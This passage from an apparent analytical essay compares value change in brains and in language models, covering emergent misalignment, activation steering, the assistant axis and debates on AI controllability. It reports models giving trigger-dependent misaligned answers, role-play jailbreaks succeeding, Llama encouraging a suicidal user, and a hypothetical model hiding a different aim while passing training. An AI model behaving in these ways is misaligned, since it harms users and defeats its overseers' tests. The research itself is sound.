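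Much more misalignment remained when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single training run. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

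The model seems to have learned to present a different character when the prompt resembles the bad examples, so it would be odd to say it has a value that applies only at sea. The resemblance can be superficial. For example, some models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing also adopted one when the prompt told them never to. More generally, a model can alter its behaviour in training while its earlier preference remains, so researchers should test for a changed value in situations that don't resemble the training.

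### What easy reversal shows

If fewer than 150 examples can undo the effects of 6,000, perhaps the insecure code hid the helpful assistant's values without replacing them, much as Barak's depression may have hidden how much he valued his relationship. In the example with invented numbers, the honest assistant hasn't changed, and the model just answers as that assistant less often. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives this reading some support. It reports that the bad training also weakened some other patterns of internal activity, and that strengthening them again restored good behaviour without retraining. If this reading is right, retraining changes a model's values less easily than the model's behaviour suggests.

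The other reading is that training on insecure code replaced the model's values, and training on secure code replaced them again. For a while the model had, at least in part, the dispositions of a malicious agent, and then it had those of a helpful one again. Someone who holds the surface account has no reason to look for an older value behind those dispositions. On this reading, the second change was quick because models' values are easy to change, as the original claim says.

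I find the speed of the reversal weak evidence for the first reading. Six thousand was the size of the dataset, and the misalignment may have appeared long before the model reached the end of it. Also, if a quick return to helpfulness shows that the model had helpful values all along, then a quick turn to malice shows the same about malicious values, and Wang and colleagues do trace the malicious characters to the model's earliest training. We would have to say that the model had both sets of values from the start, and it is then hard to see what having a value means.

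The traces that Dubiński and colleagues found don't settle the matter either. They show that some effects of the first training run remained after the second, but the first reading is about whether the original values remained after training on insecure code.

*Emergent misalignment and realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, is a small replication that also reversed the effect. A reader commenting on it suggested that the second round of training may make a model forget the bad examples without teaching it anything good, and pointed out that nobody had checked whether ordinary text unrelated to AI would work as well. If a misaligned model became helpful again after training on a few hundred pages about geology, the helpfulness must have come from something the model already had, because the pages would contain no examples of it. If only good advice or secure code worked, it would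 be more plausible that the second round teaches the model good behavior. Researchers could also train the repaired model on insecure code again and count how many examples it took to bring the misalignment back. If it took far fewer than the first time, the repair had mostly hidden the effects of the bad training.

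## Direct changes to brains and to networks' internal activity

A developer who fine-tunes a model picks the examples but has little control over how they change the network. Researchers can also intervene more directly by finding a pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait, such as flattery, and strengthening or weakening it while the model is answering, without further training. Injuries, diseases, drugs and electrodes likewise act on people's brains without going through their senses, and some of them change what a person pursues or judges to be right. It is harder to tell whether they change the person's values or something else, such as mood or self-control.

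### Damage to the frontal lobes

The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron bar went through the front of his brain in 1848. We can't infer from one case what such injuries usually do, so later researchers compared groups of patients.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young et al., 2007) describes how six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex judged moral dilemmas. People need this region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, for normal social emotions. In some of the dilemmas, the only way to save several people was to do something repellent, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. The patients approved of such acts unusually often but judged other kinds of dilemma normally.

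Later studies found much the same, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. Patients with this damage differ from other people mainly when a dilemma involves seriously hurting someone with their own hands. In those cases they also decide faster, and their skin shows a weaker emotional response.

Perhaps the patients still care about saving lives as much as anyone, and the injury removed only the revulsion that holds other people back. But *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same patients behave quite differently in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. The patients turned down unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. The game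 also involved real money, while in the dilemmas the patients only said what someone ought to do, so we don't know how they would act if they faced one.

Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person for several less often than the comparison group, and showed stronger emotional responses. Both injuries more plausibly disturb processes that people use to reach a verdict, such as imagining the scene or reacting to it, than instil a concern for total welfare in one case and a respect for individual rights in the other. Nobody gave Koenigs's six patients the dilemmas before their injuries, so we have to infer the changes by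 comparing them with other people.

### Dementia and the sense that someone has gone

Frontotemporal dementia gradually damages the frontal lobes. Patients with the behavioural form may become dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. The 2026 review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* finds that they also tend to favour sacrificing one person to save several, and attributes this to blunted emotion and empathy rather than to a general failure of reasoning. But a patient who makes that choice might feel too little for the one or a good deal for the others, and counting choices doesn't show which. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) tried to find out by asking patients for their reasons.

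For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people close to patients, mostly their partners, through online support groups. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Each respondent rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits and answered four questions about identity, including how far the patient was still "the same person underneath". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer to that question was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three illnesses disrupted daily life about equally.

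Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, were by far the best predictor of these answers. With other symptoms held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Memory loss, depression and changes in traits such as humour and creativity made no measurable difference, and trouble with language made a small one. The depression result fits the common intuition that Barak was still the same man when he was depressed.

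This is evidence about how relatives see patients, and only indirectly about what the patients value. The same person supplied both sets of ratings, on average eight years after noticing the first symptoms. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may remember him as more loyal than he was. The finding about memory is also tentative, because among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, which narrowly missed statistical significance in a fairly small sample.

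When Strohminger and Nichols looked at frontotemporal dementia separately, they measured moral change by four symptoms: antisocial behaviour, apathy, lost empathy and lost inhibition. On Scheffler's account, valuing includes emotions, so a patient who has lost empathy has probably lost part of valuing other people. But a patient who has lost inhibition may still disapprove of what he does.

### Drugs that make rewards more tempting

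Dopamine agonists are drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 people with Parkinson's in Luxembourg. A screening question identified an impulse control disorder in 15.4 per cent of the 253 who took dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent of the 217 who didn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs would account for the disorder in about one user in twelve. But doctors did not assign the drugs at random, and estimates depend heavily on the method. A review by Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), *Impulse control disorders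 and dopamine agonists*, found rates between 2.6 and 34.8 per cent in people with Parkinson's.

Parkinson's can't be the whole explanation. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland, and *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports rates of 8 to 25 per cent in those patients. In one comparison, 8 per cent of people on the drugs and none of the controls screened positive for hypersexuality.

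The behaviours usually ease when patients lower the dose or stop taking the drug. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* says that lowering the dose is usually enough to help. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of the behaviours were more common among current users than among people who had stopped. A survey taken at a single time can't show that any particular patient recovered, but Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed patients over time and reported in 2018 that the disorders gradually resolved in 30 people who stopped taking the drugs. In Luxembourg, by contrast, the disorders became more common over two years among patients who were taking the drugs.

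This looks more like craving than like a new value. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* defines the disorders as a failure to resist impulses to do something pleasurable but harmful. On Watson's account, such a patient is like the squash player who wants to hit his opponent but sees no value in doing so. But the definition partly assumes this conclusion. A man who calmly concluded that gambling was the best use of his savings would have changed his values more clearly, yet he would fit the definition badly. Questionnaires that count hours at the casino don't distinguish him from a man who gambles and hates himself for it.

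### One patient and Johnny Cash

The most striking evidence from brain stimulation is a single case, which Mantione, Figee and Denys describe in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (2014). The patient, Mr B., had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward. His anxiety and obsessions eased within six weeks, and he then also had behavioural therapy. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 to 8. He felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

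Mr B. had never cared much about music, and his taste had stayed the same for decades: the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When his stimulators ran down or were switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

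That return is the best evidence that the current mattered, since it's hard to see why else a devoted fan would lose interest whenever a battery ran out. But it doesn't show how the current affected his taste. Mantione and colleagues didn't think Cash had become a new obsession, because Mr B. enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and didn't mind stopping. They also suggested that stimulation made him confident and that Cash's songs suited a confident man. Mr B. said the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. If so, the current changed his mood and how he saw himself, and his taste in music changed as a result.

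The current alone did not create the taste either, because he had to hear the song first. Mantione and colleagues do not report switching the stimulators off without telling him, so his expectations may have played a part. A taste for one singer is also too narrow to count as a value. But the case does show that a preference can last forty years and still depend on the state of one small part of the brain.

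### Making a bad memory good

Mr B.'s electrodes affected whatever cells lay near them. Researchers can be far more selective with mice. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) engineered cells so that those active while a mouse formed a particular memory would later fire in response to blue light. Some mice formed a memory of electric shocks, and others formed a memory of time with a female. The researchers then switched the light on whenever a mouse entered one part of a box. Mice with the bad memory avoided that part, and mice with the good memory sought it out.

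Next, each mouse had the opposite experience while the light kept its original memory cells active. If the labelled cells were in the hippocampus, the mouse's reaction reversed, so that light it had avoided now attracted it, or vice versa. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, attributes the switch to changes in the strength of the connections between those cells and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Labelled cells in the amygdala itself could not be switched, according to Asian Scientist's *Turning Bad Memories Into Good Ones, And Vice Versa?*.

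This is the most precise of the brain experiments and the clearest example of a physical change that doesn't change values. It changed the feeling attached to one memory, but the mice presumably disliked shocks and liked company as much as before. A 2026 review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, describes recent evidence that the hippocampus records what a thing is and other regions evaluate whether it is good or bad. Similarly, a man who was mugged on a street might grow fond of it after meeting his wife there, without changing his opinion of mugging.

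### How researchers find and add a direction

Researchers can intervene in a language model much more easily than in a brain. As the model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, the list at a given layer, h, changes with each input.

To find the part of h that goes with flattery, researchers collect answers in which the model flatters and answers in which it doesn't, then take the average h for each set and subtract:

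v = (average h in flattering answers) − (average h in other answers)

The result, v, is a direction: it lists how much each number typically rises or falls when the model flatters. While the model writes a new answer, the researchers replace h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α should produce more flattery and a negative α less. Suppose h has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in the others. Then v is (2, −1). If h is (2, 2) at some point in a new answer and α is 0.5, it becomes (3, 1.5), and the later layers continue from there. This is called activation steering. It changes neither the prompt nor the weights, and the old behaviour returns when the researchers stop. They could also make it permanent by building αv into the layer as a fixed offset, so the line between steering and retraining is thin.

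*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, automated the search. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The resulting vectors can strengthen, suppress or measure the trait. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, Chen and colleagues steered traits such as sycophancy and making things up, and used the vectors to detect shifts in character caused by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding an unwanted trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

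Steering has side effects, and common tests can miss them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that strengthening a persona made a model's text less coherent, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. The text became incoherent sooner when researchers pushed the model towards an extreme persona than when they suppressed one. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering produced personality traits at least as well as prompting did, but steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

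The side effects of steering depend a lot on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. One kept the model within about 3 points of its usual MMLU score, while another lowered the score by 16 points because it also steered the model on ordinary text that wasn't dishonest.

### The assistant axis

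While Chen and colleagues looked for single traits, Lu and colleagues looked for whole characters in three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. They used another model to discard answers that weren't in character. They then averaged h over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that role, and subtracted the average of these role vectors from the vector for the model's default assistant. They call the resulting direction the assistant axis.

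Moving a model along this axis changed who it claimed to be. When Lu and colleagues told Alibaba's Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The axis also affected how models responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this study told the model to play a character who complies with harmful requests, and they worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Without them, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5 per cent of the same kind of request.

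To counter the jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used a gentler form of steering called activation capping, which intervenes only when a model has moved too far from the assistant. Let v now be the axis, scaled to length 1, and let ⟨h, v⟩ measure how far h lies along it. If this falls below a threshold τ, capping raises it to τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 2. If h is (3, 1), then ⟨h, v⟩ is 2.6, which is above τ, so capping leaves h unchanged. If h is (1, 0.5), then ⟨h, v⟩ is 1, so capping adds (2 − 1)v to h. This changes h to (1.6, 1.3) and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 2.

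Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few improved slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests and jailbreaks, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. All three models were also much less capable than the leading systems.

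Models also drifted along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant when helping with code and moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a user who hinted at suicide. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

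### Accidents and controlled experiments

The two kinds of evidence differ most in how much the researchers controlled.

| Intervention | Did anyone intend this effect? | What researchers compared | After the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal injury | No | Patients with other people | The damage is permanent |
| Frontotemporal dementia | No | Patients with relatives' memories of them | The disease gets worse |
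| Dopamine agonists | No | Mostly users with non-users | The behaviours usually ease |
| Mr B.'s stimulators | No | One man with the current on and off | His old taste returned |
| Light on mouse memory cells | Yes | The same mice before and after | The reversed reaction remained in later tests |
| Steering or capping | Yes | The same model and prompts with and without it | The old behaviour returns at once |

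Steering affects the next token a model produces. Brain interventions can also act quickly, but this is clearest when the intervention stops, as when Mr B.'s batteries ran out. His new taste had taken months to appear, and the changes caused by dementia take years. A drug reaches dopamine receptors throughout the brain, so it probably changes more than one thing.

Researchers can repeat a steering experiment thousands of times because they can read and set every number in the network, but they cannot reverse the frontal lobe damage in Koenigs's patients and test them again. A steering vector is still less precise than it sounds, because it can encode much besides the trait it is named after, as the damage to coherence suggests.

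### A new value or a new character

The assistant axis does not seem to measure values. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but that models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis therefore shows how far it has moved from its usual character, but little about what the new character values. Capping makes harmful answers rarer by keeping the model in a character that seldom gives them. If values belong to the character, capping preserves the assistant's values and does not change the values of any character.

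Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, came closer to steering a value itself. They built about 26,000 pairs of answers covering 20 values based on Schwartz's circle. In each pair, one answer expresses a value and the other is neutral. They then used seven methods to find a vector for each value in a version of Qwen 3.5. Four of the methods use the difference in the model's activity between the two answers, as in the flattery example. The other three search for a vector that makes the desired answer more likely.

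Schwartz's theory predicts how similar these vectors should be. With 20 values spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is cos(18k°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The actual similarities correlated with the predicted ones at 0.27 to 0.51 for the four methods based on differences in activity, but only at 0.03 to 0.12 for the three based on search, which is no better than chance.

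Both groups of methods were about equally good at getting the model to choose answers that expressed the target value, but they affected the other 19 values differently. Vectors from the first group tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, which resembles what Maio and colleagues found in students. Vectors from the second group affected related values much less predictably. Testing only the target value would have made all seven methods look similar.

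Overlap in the dataset may explain part of this. Many of the arguments behind it express several values at once, so neighbouring values may share examples, which would make their vectors similar whatever the model had learned. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with only one value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained. The test was also only a choice between two written answers, so we don't know whether a steered model would act on the value in a long task. The best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, which is closer to the assistants people use.

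None of the patient studies measured a whole set of values this way. If Mr B. had also cared more about excitement and less about security whenever his stimulators were on, and had chosen his holidays and investments accordingly, it would be much easier to believe that the current had changed his values as well as his taste in music.

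## Whether access or physical make-up explains the difference

Mr B.'s surgeons could reach only one small part of his brain, and they gave him a taste for Johnny Cash without meaning to. Researchers who steer a network can set any number inside it and keep trying until they get roughly the effect they want. This difference could come from write access, which is the ability to change the mechanism behind behaviour directly rather than only through what the person or network perceives. It could also come from the substrate, since networks run on computer chips and brains are living tissue, or from the design, since networks and brains differ in how they are organised and how they learn.

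If access explains most of the contrast, the claim that people's values resist change and models' values don't is mainly about what outsiders can do to each, even though it sounds like a claim about what people and models are.

### Three kinds of influence

In 2023, the researcher Quintin Pope compared ways of controlling people and models and sorted them into three kinds. Prompting changes what someone perceives. Among people, it includes offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. Training changes how someone will act in future by intervening in how they learn. Parenting, schooling and government propaganda are attempts to do this. A cognitive intervention alters someone's thinking directly. People do this to each other rarely and crudely, for example by getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable.

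Pope argues that all three are more powerful when used on a model than on a person. A developer controls everything the model perceives, can try one prompt after another without the model knowing, and faces no consequences for lying to or threatening it. In training, the developer sets the data and the rewards and can test the result in millions of situations. Developers also routinely use cognitive interventions equivalent to putting electrodes in an employee's reward centres, which an employer is not allowed to do.

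Even in the fairer comparison, between arguments put to a person and arguments typed into a prompt, a model can look easier to change just because it allows more fresh attempts, however firmly it holds its values. Suppose each persuasive message has a 2 per cent chance of working on either a person or a model. A person will remember the first attempt, so only that one is fresh. Someone who tries 100 different messages on the model, each in a new conversation, has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent.

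Pope argues that jailbreaks don't show that models are hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling a model. In his view, a model typically behaves as the last person to intervene intended. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that nobody controls these models, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who wants a model to have particular values, because the next person to intervene may want different ones.

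### What full access to a brain might allow

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, makes a stronger claim about access. Scanners show only coarse traces of brain activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. If we could observe and modify everything in a brain, she argues, an optimisation algorithm could calculate which changes to the synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. She and Pope repeated this argument almost word for word in a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*. If they are right, people seem unusually resistant to change only because we lack this access to their brains.

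A network's developer can make this calculation because every step from input to output is known arithmetic. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the steps and finds in one pass how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Without such a method, an editor could nudge each synapse separately and watch what happened. At one synapse a second, 100 trillion synapses would take about 3 million years. Better searches would need fewer trials, but reaching every synapse still wouldn't be enough by itself.

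Belrose adds that an innate reward system already updates the brain's circuits directly, which she calls a crude form of the same method. She credits this system with giving nearly everyone empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. It may be part of why people's priorities are hard to shift for long, since it keeps working throughout life, while a developer's scoring of a model ends when training does.

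### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) responds to the joint essay. Byrnes agrees that anyone who has trained a language model can view all its weights and adjust them by gradient descent, and that nobody can do this even to a mouse. But he distinguishes changing a network from understanding it. Finding a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades, whereas an aeroplane's designers can probably explain fairly soon why it tends to pitch left in thin air.

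Byrnes also disagrees with Pope and Belrose about where people's values come from. They describe adults as shaping children with crude tools. Byrnes attributes values mostly to innate drives that make children want to fit in and copy others, and he finds it almost as strange to credit parents with a child's kindness as with the child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, persuasion often fails because it doesn't change the drives behind a person's values. That explanation depends on the design of brains as well as on access to them.

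He describes several other differences in design that would remain even if an editor could reach every synapse:

- A brain learns while it thinks, so test results for it could go out of date as soon as its owner read the morning paper.
- A person can keep a secret desire for years, and the millions of thoughts they have in the meantime needn't erase it. Byrnes's guess is that brains edit desires by a much cruder process than gradient descent.
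- Brains keep expectations and desires separate. In a language model, there is no obvious difference between expecting the next word to be "yes" and wanting it to be "yes".

In the discussion that followed, Belrose replied that testers could let a system learn for a while in different environments and include the results. She also denied that brains separate expectations from desires so cleanly. Byrnes conceded that reading one newspaper probably wouldn't change a person much, but thought the relevant question was whether values change over years. That is also the right question to ask about a lasting priority, but answering it requires much slower tests.

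Byrnes was writing about future AI systems with a brain-like design, not about editing people. But an emulation would be as brain-like as a computer program can get, so his points apply to it. They suggest that what an editor can do with full access depends on the system's design, though they don't show that access is unimportant.

### Many changes that pass the same tests

Another objection is that many different behaviours are consistent with any set of training examples, and only some of them are what the trainer wanted. A reader's comment on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report about training powerful AI, makes this point. The objection would apply to a brain as much as to a network, and the shop assistant trained to push the Arden is an example.

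The three-weight network used earlier to explain fine-tuning shows how this happens. The trained answer responded to the weights in the proportions (2, 1, 0), and an untested answer in the proportions (1, 0, 3). Suppose a developer wants to make the trained answer about 5 per cent more probable, which means raising its log-probability by 0.05. Each of these changes does exactly that:

| Change to the three weights | Log-probability of the trained answer | Log-probability of the untested answer |
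|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01, 0) | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| (0, 0.05, 0) | +0.05 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0.01, −0.1) | +0.05 | −0.28 |

Depending on the change, the untested answer becomes 2 per cent more probable, stays the same, or becomes 24 per cent less probable. A gradient step makes the change in the top row because it is the smallest one that works. There is no reason to expect the developer would have chosen the smallest change. With billions of weights, vastly more changes would work.

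Belrose thinks gradient descent strongly favours simple solutions, so it would tend to remove a secret plan that didn't help the model score well. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that a capable system with a quite different aim could understand that it needed a high score and get one, and training would then exert no pressure to change the aim. Neither side offers an experiment that settles this. But the models that gave bad answers mainly when the user mentioned fishing did well on ordinary questions, so a model can pass a test and still behave very differently outside it.

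The claim about full access to a brain is therefore plausible for testable behaviour, if the editor can also calculate the changes. It is weaker for values, which have to guide choices in untested situations.

### Five parts of write access

"Access" covers several abilities, and someone can have some without the others. It helps to divide write access into five parts: reaching every parameter, knowing which direction to change each one, copying and restoring the system, specifying the target, and having permission to act.

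A developer can reach every weight of a language model, while a neurosurgeon can reach only the tissue around an electrode, and a doctor only what a drug binds to. The owner of a brain emulation could reach every simulated synapse, because the emulation would be a file.

A developer also knows which way to change a network to move any score that can be written as a suitable formula, even without much insight into the network. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* stresses the huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Belrose answered a similar complaint by saying that running an optimiser takes almost no resources and is enough to align a model well. By contrast, a neurosurgeon has only a rough idea of which way to change a brain, mostly from earlier patients.

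The owner of an emulation might not know the direction either. Simulated neurons would either fire or not, so a tiny change to a synapse would often have no effect and occasionally a large one, which makes gradients hard to use. The 2026 memo on brain emulation assumes that an emulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so ten minutes of thought would take 6 million steps. The owner would have to trace the effect of each synapse back through all of them. Researchers might find shortcuts, but an emulation wouldn't come with a ready-made counterpart to fine-tuning.

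A developer can easily copy a language model or restore an earlier version, and the owner of a brain emulation could do the same. A surgeon can switch off a brain stimulator, but the patient keeps the memories and habits formed while it was on.

Nobody can fully specify the target. A developer can write a score for good answers, but *Some quick thoughts* argues that we don't know how to specify a goal that would be safe for a superintelligent system to pursue. The essay notes that parents avoid this problem because their children already want similar things. A neurosurgeon usually has a modest target, such as fewer obsessions. The owner of an emulation might have an advantage if the aim were only to preserve the person's values, because a saved copy could serve as the standard. But the owner could still compare the emulation with the copy only in the situations they thought to test.

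Permission depends on law and custom. Developers may do almost anything to their own models, while a surgeon needs a patient's consent and a medical reason. An emulation might have all the rights of a person, some of them, or none, as with a program.

The table sets out five cases. It leaves out the target, which nobody can fully specify in any of them.

| Case | Substrate | Design | Reaches every parameter | Knows the direction | Can copy and restore | Permission |
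|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Living tissue | Brain | No | No | No | To persuade |
| Person under drugs or stimulation | Living tissue | Brain | No, only some cells or receptors | Roughly | No, but can often stop the treatment | With consent |
| Model reached only by prompts | Computer chips | Network | No | No, but can try many prompts | Can start a new conversation | Within the provider's rules |
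| Model whose weights are open to the editor | Computer chips | Network | Yes | Yes, for a suitable score | Yes | Usually |
| Emulation, open to its owner | Computer chips | Brain | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unsettled |

The two models in the table can have the same weights, design and substrate. A customer who has the weights can fine-tune the model and make changes that last into new conversations, while a customer who can only type prompts can't. Access therefore explains at least part of how easy a system is to change. Drugs and brain stimulation suggest the same about people, since they sometimes change what someone pursues within weeks, even after decades of steady habits. But each comparison is within one kind of system, so neither can show whether access explains the whole difference between people and models.

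### What an emulation would separate

A brain emulation would keep the brain's design but run on a computer. Comparing it with the original person would test the effect of substrate, and comparing it with a language model would test the effect of design. But if its owner had full access to it, the emulation would differ from the person in both substrate and access. A clean test needs two versions of the same emulation, one that outsiders can edit and one that they can only talk to and can't restart.

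| Explanation | Emulation that outsiders can only talk to | Emulation open to editing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | As hard to change as the person | About as easy to change as a model with open weights |
| Substrate | Easier to change than the person | Easier to change than the person |
| Design | As hard to change as the person | Harder to change in a chosen way than a model with open weights |

Physical make-up looks like the weakest explanation. By definition, a faithful emulation of a person behaves as that person would, so an argument that doesn't persuade the person shouldn't persuade the emulation either. Anyone who expects otherwise probably doubts that a faithful emulation is possible, which is a different objection. Living tissue does protect people's values, but apparently by making brains hard to reach and impossible to copy, which is a difference in access.

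Access and design are harder to rank as explanations. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for the emulation that outsiders can only talk to, but to different predictions for the one they can edit. Researchers can't yet test this, even on a small scale, because no such emulation exists and the best whole-worm model can't learn.

### Editing an emulation

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an owner who didn't know which synapses to change could still change an emulation by trial and error. The owner saves an emulation, makes thousands or millions of copies, gives them different kinds of education, and tests them all. The owner then uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. If the results follow a normal curve, the best of 1,000 copies should score about 3.2 standard deviations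 above their average. The standard deviation may be small because the copies all come from one person, but the owner could repeat the process many times.

Shulman also considers altering an emulation's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. His main concern is productivity, but he says the same methods could produce emulations with trusted motives. An owner could put copies through staged situations and watch their software directly.

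Copies would still drift apart as they had different experiences. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. He imagines a police force or army of billions of identical copies that never drift, which could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Its values would be extremely stable, but only because someone kept resetting the copies. This wouldn't be evidence that the original person's values were unusually firm, just as getting the same answers from a stored copy of ChatGPT ten years later wouldn't be evidence that its values were firm.

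Shulman's scheme requires copies that accept deletion for the sake of the group, and he notes that emulations that care mainly about themselves would rather escape. He also warns that fierce competition could push owners to make changes that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it may help people build safe AI.

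An emulation might also change in ways that nobody chose if its learning rules are slightly wrong, a risk described in the 2026 memo. According to the memo, learning rules are more delicate than the moment-to-moment responses of neurons. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, a class of sedatives interferes with forming memories, and a one-amino-acid difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A flawed emulation might therefore talk just like the original on its first day but have noticeably different priorities a year later.

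These effects are evidence about drugs and genes, not emulations, and many people take antidepressants for years without acquiring new values. Still, the memo makes it plausible that an emulation would be easy to change by accident and hard to change as intended. A language model might be easier to change as intended, and less likely to change by accident, if its developer can calculate a gradient.

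Keeping an emulation's file secure might not be enough, either. Pope describes an attack in which somebody builds a model of how a particular person learns, searches for experiences that would change the model's values, and then arranges those experiences for the person. In 2023 he doubted that existing language models could imitate anyone's learning well enough, but thought somebody could build one that could. Another copy of an emulation would be an almost perfect imitation, so an attacker who had stolen one copy could search for a conversation that changed its values, and then repeat that conversation with a copy they could only talk to.

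### The practical reply

Someone who has to protect a value now may think it doesn't matter whether access or physical make-up explains the difference. Developers have write access to models, and nobody has it to living people. A thief who steals a model's weights can fine-tune away its caution in an afternoon, but couldn't do the same to an employee by stealing her personnel file. That difference is real even if it comes entirely from access rather than physical make-up.

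This is a good reason to guard model weights and to give living people some of the most important decisions. But it is a poor reason to prefer emulations to models, because the protection comes from having a brain that nobody can rewrite or copy, and an emulation can be rewritten and copied. A supporter of emulation would need to show that the brain's design keeps a value in place even when the emulation's owner can edit the file, or that law and good security would stop the owner from trying.

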